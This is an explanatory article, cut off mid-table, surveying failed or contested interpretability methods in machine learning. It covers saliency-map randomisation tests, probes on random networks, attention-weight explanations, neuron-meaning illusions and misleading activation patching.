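# What interpretability's published failures and abandoned methods have taught the field

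## What counts as a failure in interpretability research?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network and why the network behaves as it does. Engineers design how a network learns, but nobody writes down what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what these systems can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as the systems grow. Researchers trying to close it have published many explanations that failed later tests. A negative result is a finding that a method or explanation did not do what its authors claimed or hoped.

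### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, grouped into layers. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from those of the layer before. The numbers an internal layer produces for a particular input are called its activations. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still study, has 12 layers and passes 768 numbers per token from one layer to the next.

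Such a list is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much each number changes, relative to the others, as the point moves. Many researchers suspect that networks store concepts as directions, so that the further a point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fed models short invented film reviews that described the movie with adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible", and looked for a direction in the activations that separated positive from negative. They used five methods, the simplest of which subtracts the average activation on the negative adjectives from the average on the positive ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods found similar directions. The cosine similarity between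 any two was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, while a random direction scored at most 0.024 against any of them.

The main tools of the field are easiest to explain on this example.

- **Saliency map.** This is a picture or list of scores marking the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the output. On a review that the network classed as positive, "great" might be dark and "the" nearly white. Many of these methods calculate how much the output would shift if each part of the input changed very slightly.
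- **Linear probe.** This is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. A sentiment probe gives each number in the activation *a* a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum *w·a* into a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e^(−w·a)). The weights *w* are themselves a direction.
- **Sparse autoencoder (SAE).** A probe needs labelled examples of one concept, whereas an SAE looks for concepts without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, *a* ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the strengths *f* at zero. Each dictionary entry, with its strength, is a latent, and a person or another model then names it by looking at the texts on which it is most active.
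- **Ablation.** Researchers remove or replace a component's activation and watch the output. Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction throughout a model that had been getting every review in a test set right. Its accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Erasing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.
- **Activation patching.** Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. One might save the activations for "This movie was great", start the model on "This movie was terrible", and swap in a single saved activation. If the output swings towards praise, that activation carried some of the difference between the two sentences.
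- **Circuit.** This is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. For the toy reviews, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Some of the heads copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb onto the later word "movie", and others read all three places to produce the final word.

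Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction instead of erasing it. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue a glowing review while they added more and more of the negative sentiment direction, and the continuations became steadily more hostile.

These tools yield different kinds of evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Ablation can go further and show that a component matters, but several explanations of what the component does may predict the same damage. Other components may also compensate for the loss, so that the damage understates the component's normal contribution.

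The sentiment study shows how much an explanation can leave unexplained. Patching the circuit at the adjective and the verb flipped 97% of the model's predictions, but patching the same places along the sentiment direction alone flipped only 58.3%. The direction therefore accounts for most of the effect, and something else in those activations accounts for the rest.

### Why failures are hard to see

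People can tell when a spam filter fails because they know which messages are spam. Failures in interpretability are harder to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives toy networks as an exception, when a person has set the weights by hand and so already knows the algorithm. But a method that recovers a known algorithm from a toy network may still fail on a network that learned its own.

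*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the network computes. The two are easy to confuse when there is no known correct explanation to check against, because people may then judge an explanation by how sensible it looks. For example, a saliency map that highlights "great" in a positive review is plausible because a human reader would have picked the same word, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the exclamation mark instead.

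Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations make users better at their jobs does not establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful account of the reasons.

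Researchers can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test its consequences. Karvonen and colleagues give an example from programming. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the error. If so, neutral names should remove it, and with the names "a" and "b" it appeared once in 30 attempts. This explanation concerns the model's behaviour rather than its internals, but researchers can test internal explanations in the same way. They can delete the words that a saliency map marks as important, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the output matches what the explanation predicts.

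All of these tests stand in for the comparison nobody can make. They rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary between tasks and models. An explanation may therefore fail because the test was poor.

An explanation also doesn't have to be perfect to succeed. Because it simplifies the network, there will always be some input on which the two differ, and Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept "disproving" methods by finding one. They wanted degrees of faithfulness instead, so that a method could be called faithful enough for a given use. Whether something has failed therefore depends on what was claimed for it. If the claim is that the nine attention heads are the main route by which sentiment reaches the output, a few reviews where sentiment takes another route don't disprove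 that claim, though they would disprove the claim that there is no other route.

### Five kinds of failure

Failures come to light in five ways, which should be kept apart because they support quite different conclusions. A method may give the same output for a random network as for a trained one. It may do worse than a baseline, a method that is simpler or uses fewer resources, on the same task. A finding may not replicate or generalise. Two explanations of one network may conflict. Researchers may also drop a method that nobody has refuted.

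An interpretability method can fail by giving the same output for a random network as for a trained one. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using the standard analysis of the day. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar problem with sentiment probes. Researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model did much better than chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the probes on the random copies at any layer.

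A random network still passes along traces of the words it receives, and a probe can learn from those traces. So the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training gave BERT a representation of sentiment, though BERT may still have one. This check is called a randomisation control, and some well-known saliency maps failed it too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran it on sparse autoencoders and often found similar scores for trained and random models. But the scores did not reflect a real difference between the latents, which were less tied to single words in the trained models' later layers.

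**Losing to a baseline.** Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation transcript, while others could also consult one of three tools that read activations, SAEs among them. None of the tools improved the predictions. The comparisons in which SAEs lost to linear probes are failures of the same kind. These results measure usefulness on a task, and the losing tool's output may still be accurate. In the prompt-edit test, the tools' outputs informed some predictions but misled the agent in others. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately planted quirks, which suggests that success on planted quirks does not carry over to this task.

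**Not replicating or generalising.** In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an SAE feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found using chat-formatted text and that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They also give an invented example of how this can happen. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, only new data can distinguish a neuron that responds to "doctor" from one that responds to "male". A finding that fails on new data may still hold in the original setting, and the mistake was to claim that it applied more widely. Failure on the original data is more serious, since the finding may have been an accident of one run or one analyst's choices.

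*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of conflicting explanations. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. One researcher ablates B, sees that the output still equals X, and concludes that A is the circuit. Another ablates A and concludes that B is the circuit. Both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and are as small as possible, and more data of the same kind will never give a reason to choose one over the other.

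Different interventions will distinguish these explanations. If we force A to 0 when X is 1, the real network still outputs 1 because B is intact, but the circuit consisting of A alone predicts 0. Forcing B to 0 rules out the circuit consisting of B alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both parts. A conflict between explanations may therefore mean that somebody made an error, or that the evidence was never enough to single out an answer. The second possibility is not limited to small examples like this one. Méloux and colleagues, whose work *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on, concluded that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation by the field's own criteria.

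Researchers have dropped some methods without refuting them. They once relied heavily on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and on a related technique, non-negative matrix factorisation. Sharkey and colleagues report that neither is still a leading way to break language models into parts. The reason was largely theoretical. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. These two techniques cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can, so researchers moved to SAEs.

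That is a sensible reason to expect more from the newer method, but it does not make the older one's findings false. Principal component analysis was one of the five methods Tigges and colleagues used, and its sentiment direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the one from the linear probe. A method's disappearance from new papers is evidence about where researchers expect progress, but somebody would still have to test whether its results were faithful.

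## Why did saliency maps fail tests of faithfulness?

Some popular kinds of saliency map still outline the bird in a picture of a bird after researchers replace every weight in the network with a random number. This defect was easy to miss because the maps look sensible. Similarly, probes trained on randomized copies of BERT did about as well as probes trained on the real one.

### From gradient to picture

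An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives each class a score. To make the simplest saliency map, a researcher picks one class, say "dog", and calculates how quickly its score S would change if each pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter. This rate is the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, and the derivatives for all the pixels form the gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). The map is a picture the same size as the input, bright wherever the derivative is large.

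Plain gradient maps look noisy, so researchers devised variants. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of regions. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens this map by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map.

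Researchers mostly compared variants of saliency maps by eye. According to a passage Chaszczewicz quotes from the SmoothGrad paper, there were no known correct maps to measure against, so the paper followed earlier work and judged the maps visually.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the requirement that an explanation of a model should depend on the model's weights. For example, the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has gradient (w₁, w₂), because raising x₁ by one unit raises f by w₁ whatever the inputs are, and likewise for x₂ and w₂. With weights (3, −1), the first input has three times the influence of the second and pushes in the opposite direction. With weights (0.2, 2), the second input has ten times the influence of the first. An explanation that was the same for both models would be wrong about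 at least one of them.

Their first test applies this to real networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output end, and compared the maps before and after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

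"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of its largest model, Inception v3, in 17 steps. This model is an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The paper also tested a small convolutional network and a simpler multi-layer network, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). It compared maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance, calculated once with the signs of the scores and once without. For the ImageNet maps, it also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of local edges.

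The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps showed no change under weight randomisation in any of the networks, however much of the network was random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps looked different but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Without signs, it stayed high, and the outline of the bird was still visible after several more steps. The two-input model shows why. If x = (5, 0), gradient × input gives (5w₁, 0). The second entry is zero whatever the weights are, and the first is nearly always nonzero, with a sign that depends on w₁. In a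 picture of a white digit on a black background, where black counts as zero, the product therefore traces the digit whatever the network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly replied that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept. That is correct, but many published heatmaps show only the size of each score, and a reader could not use those to tell a trained network from a randomized one.

### Why a failing map can look right

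An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, and Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues traced the maps' resemblance to edge detection in a network with a single layer. The network slides one 3×3 filter across the image, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights the filter applied to that pixel wherever its response was positive. In a flat patch of sky, the responses around a pixel are all positive or all negative, so every pixel gets the same value. Along the edge of a wing, some are positive and some negative, so the value changes. Edges therefore show up even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues only guessed that the same happens in deeper networks, though they also cite theoretical work by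 Nie and colleagues in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

A saliency map that traces outlines will usually highlight the object the network predicted, because objects have outlines. Someone who already believes that the network recognised a bird, for example, will take the map as confirmation.

### Does failing the test condemn the method?

The images in these tests mostly show one object in the middle of the frame. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that this choice of images could have determined the results. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the strokes, so a correct map of it might highlight the digit too. The two maps would then match even though the method works properly. In causal terms, the task is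 a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

They therefore built tasks in which a correct map would not simply show everything in the image. In the first, they chose half of the digit images at random, deleted the bottom half of each digit, and trained a network to identify the incomplete ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to identify the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed all three tests. Its map for the fine-tuned network covered only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one without the fine-tuning covered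 both photographs.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. The evidence is narrower than that of the original study, since Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and compared example maps by eye. For an ordinary photograph of one centred object, the map of a broken network may still look like the map of a good one. The plain gradient also passed their version of the test, so Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gave no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods at all.

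*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to random weights, which fits the original results. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues objected to randomising from the output layer down and ranking methods by how much their maps change. The ranking conflicted with another kind of test. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) found regions that mattered more to the network's answer than those found by the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs to each unit. Like guided backpropagation, it does poorly under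 randomisation. Several of the authors had helped to develop LRP, but their explanations for the conflict can be checked independently.

One problem is that a method can score well by producing noise. SSIM contains the factor (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of those patches, and C₂ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is near zero and the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

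A partly randomised network may still behave much as it did before. Strong activations in the intact lower layers tend to keep dominating the output even when the weights above them are random. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should stay similar in such a case, and a method that produced a completely different map would exaggerate the change.

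Binder and colleagues accepted the principle behind the test but recommended using it only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all. They admitted that blurring is also flawed, because it creates images unlike any the network has seen and because different ways of hiding a region give different results.

### A limit that better tests cannot remove

Feature attribution methods, which include saliency maps, give each part of an input a score. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its output on a reference input, or its average output over many reference inputs. It is linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each. Integrated Gradients has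 both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of each part of the input over combinations of the other parts. For any moderately rich model class, which easily includes neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the input. In the worst case, any rule for reading the scores raises false alarms at least as often as it detects the behaviour in question.

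Two models can give an input the same attribution even when increasing that input would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Suppose two lending models score applicants by income alone, the reference income is 0, and an applicant's income is 5. Both models output 2 at the reference and 8 at the applicant's income, but Model A's output is still rising at 5, while Model B's peaked at 4 and is falling. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output from the reference, so income gets 8 − 2 = 6 in both models. An applicant who takes the 6 to mean that more income would help is right about Model A but wrong about Model B. With linearity, the same argument applies to models with many inputs, because a model can be a sum of such curves, one for each input.

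The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to bend between the reference and the applicant, and the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the model had to be a straight line, an attribution of 6 over a distance of 5 would fix the slope at 1.2, and the user could predict the effect of any change in income. The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient would be positive for A and negative for B, which is right for a very small change in income but may be wrong for a large one. A user can also run the model again with an income of 5.5 or 6, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that such repeated queries can outperform much more complex attribution methods once the user has a definite question.

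Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both of the theorem's requirements, but meeting them guarantees little about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the theorem too loosely as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem shows that users cannot tell from the score whether a trained network behaves like model B, though it does not show that trained networks usually behave this way.

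### Do the maps help people predict a model?

A map might be imperfectly faithful and still teach people something. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants recruited online. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. They then guessed the model's answers on seven new images without maps. Each participant went through both steps three times. One group never saw maps. Another saw maps that marked visually striking areas without using the model, to check whether any coloured overlay would help by making people pay more attention.

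Participants predicted a model's answers in three tasks. The first model used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. It got half of the examples wrong, so knowing about dogs didn't help participants predict its answers. The second model sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. The third model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants predicted correctly in the final round.

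| Map shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map made without the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image one at a time gave a statistically significant benefit on huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

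Colin and colleagues suspected that saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. A person who sees the snow behind a dog highlighted can guess the model's rule, but one who sees the ears of both kinds of fox highlighted still doesn't know whether the model relies on their length, colour or tip shape. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That comparison rests on three datasets, so it is suggestive at best.

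They also measured faithfulness by deleting each map's highest-ranked pixels and recording the drop in the model's score. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Here, methods that did better on the deletion measure were no more useful to people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. However, the deletion measure has the same weakness as blurring.

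### What can people still use them for?

The husky result suggests using saliency maps to catch models that rely on shortcuts. In a well-known case, LRP applied to a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on pictures of horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether a map would have highlighted the watermark even if the model hadn't relied on it. They trained some networks on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, others on photographs in which half of the dogs and half of the cats did, and others on photographs without watermarks. The first group did use the watermark, since their accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance) when it stopped being informative.

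The maps hardly reflected this. Five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, gave a visible watermark about twice the importance of an average pixel, even in networks that had never seen one during training. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%. A simple edge filter gave similar maps. The study did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, but it does undermine the inference that a model relies on a watermark because the map highlights it.

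*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that people may also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a map that correctly exposes a shortcut because it isn't the map they expected. Comparing many maps may work better than inspecting one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a technique that clusters images by their attribution maps, often using scores from deeper layers. The clusters can separate strategies that overlap in the image, such as reliance on background texture and on an overall colour cast, which a person would struggle to tell apart from single heatmaps. A cluster only suggests that the model relies on a particular cue, and the direct test is to remove that cue and run the model again.

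In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of fully AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and tested 17 kinds of saliency map by blurring the regions each one highlighted. As a further diagnostic, they repeated the test on photographs in which an AI tool had changed only one area. Eight of the maps lowered the detector's score by more than a random map did on fully generated photographs, and 12 did on edited ones. No variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either. No map beat the random one with an earlier detector, which had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. That detector's output barely changed in response to the edits, so there was little for a map to explain. Filling the regions with an average colour instead of blurring them also reversed the result for one family of maps on that detector. Kuturin and colleagues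 offer their chosen map as "a localiser, not an explanation", but its score for overlap with the edited area was 0.466, only slightly above the 0.462 for a blob that always sits in the centre.

A saliency map used for debugging has to explain the output that people use. Some networks predict an angle by producing two numbers and keeping only the direction of the vector they form. A map of the raw numbers can highlight pixels that affect only the vector's length, which is discarded. In synthetic tasks of this general kind, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found that standard methods placed 24% to 72% of their attribution on inputs that could not change the prediction. Applying the same methods to the final prediction addresses that error without retraining the model.

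Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution also report the choices behind it, such as the reference input and how the method hides a feature. Some applied work now includes the randomisation test as a routine check, in the yes-or-no form that Binder and colleagues recommended. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) randomised the last stages of its classifier. The Grad-CAM maps had highlighted the hand when the network was trained, but became nearly uniform after randomisation. Each cell of the maps covers 16 by 16 pixels, so they can show that the evidence lies on the hand but cannot separate one finger from the next.

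## How did readings of attention weights, neurons and probes mislead?

Attention weights looked more trustworthy than saliency scores because the network itself computes them while producing its output, whereas saliency methods calculate their scores afterward. Researchers also read meaning from single neurons, directions in the activations and the success of probes. All of these are real quantities inside a network, but researchers drew conclusions from them that later tests did not support.

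### Attention weights

A text classifier with attention turns each word of a review into a hidden state, h₁, h₂ and so on. It gives each state a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …. Many papers presented the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the prediction, such as "waste" in a review classified as negative, and printed the review with those words highlighted.

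Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mostly tested BiLSTMs, networks that read a text forwards and backwards. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. On posts about hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1.

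Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. For one review containing the words "what a waste of time", the classifier put a large weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words give the diagnosis away. Moving the weights off those words did change the positive predictions.

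The likely cause is that a BiLSTM's state at "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so the weight on that state does not apply to the word alone. If every state were the same vector h, the weighted sum would be h whatever the weights were. This explanation fits the results from a simpler network in which each state depended on only one word, where the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

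Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same output. Jain and Wallace had also picked new weights for each review separately, and a trained network might never produce them. A prediction can also have more than one explanation, so finding a second does not make the first false.

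Some of the datasets were also poor tests of attention, because models hardly needed it to do well on them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a classifier to give every word the same weight, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on news articles was 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. Shuffling the weights will hardly matter on a task like that.

For the remaining datasets, they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but they could not shift the attention as far as in the review-by-review search. They then gave different sets of attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On IMDb, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitator's weights. But on a task about types of anaemia, the imitator's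 weights worked as well as the original's.

The learned attention weights therefore tend to mark words that help predict the label. This doesn't show that the network relied on those words, since a word can be informative about a review without having influenced this classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make anyone seeking a single faithful explanation cautious.

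Other experiments also count against reading attention weights literally. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights of trained classifiers and found that larger weights tended to matter more, but that rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a training method that lowers the weights on chosen words even though the model demonstrably still relies on them, so a low weight does not prove that a word was unimportant.

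Most of that debate concerned classifiers with a single attention layer, whereas current language models have many attention heads in every layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when a model is told not to use a particular word. When the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, the average attention weight on the word in the instruction was 0.012 if the model complied and 0.011 if it did not. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages therefore did not show why the model complied in some cases and not in others.

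In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) describe why their own attempt to interpret a model through attention failed. They had hoped to find attention heads that link "Labradoodle" to "dog", which would show how a model represents the relation between a breed and its species. This approach assumes that the activation at the position of "Labradoodle" still represents that word in later layers, but by the middle layers its similarity to the word's original vector had dropped substantially. The attention diagrams also still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the word vectors or added noise to the attention scores.

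The second finding is a failed randomisation control, as when some saliency maps show outlines for random networks. The first is less decisive, because a layer can change a word's vector greatly and still preserve the word's identity in another form. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for the attention experiments, so the size of either effect is hard to judge.

### A neuron with three meanings

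Researchers often name a neuron, like an SAE latent, after the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the last layer of BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that described historical events and began with dates. In novels, the sentences that activated it most were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

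Anyone with only the Quora data would have concluded that one neuron responded to songs. To see how often a single dataset would be misleading in this way, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. They also both found one in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction, so the patterns were not good evidence that individual neurons were meaningful.

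Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other, so they often have something in common. In another dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different part of the space and have something else in common.

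The frequency of a particular word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activity for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia sets, but for only 7.4% in both. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "dataset-level concept direction" for a direction that tracks a concept within a single dataset. They studied few neurons and mainly one layer of one model, but it takes little work to test a proposed meaning on a second dataset or compare it with a random direction.

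### A patch through a dormant pathway

A neuron's top examples show only what correlates with its activity, whereas activation patching tests what the activity causes. Researchers can also patch along a single direction, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment. If a and b are the activations in the first and second runs, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is b + (v·a − v·b)v, which has a's value along v and otherwise matches b. When the second run then produces the first run's answer, the network appears to store the difference between the runs along v.

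Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this description of v may be wrong. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by the output weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first hidden value contains x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third carries x to the output.

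We can now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden values (1, 0, 1) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third value, which it left unchanged. The difference along this direction came from the first value, and the patch carried it into the second, which is normally dormant.

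Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Given the text "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They searched in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result, and in an MLP layer, a block that transforms each token's activation separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributed little to the task.

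The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed. In the last row, Makelov and colleagues first removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores. (For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part ignored by the attention heads that copy the name.)

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
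|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
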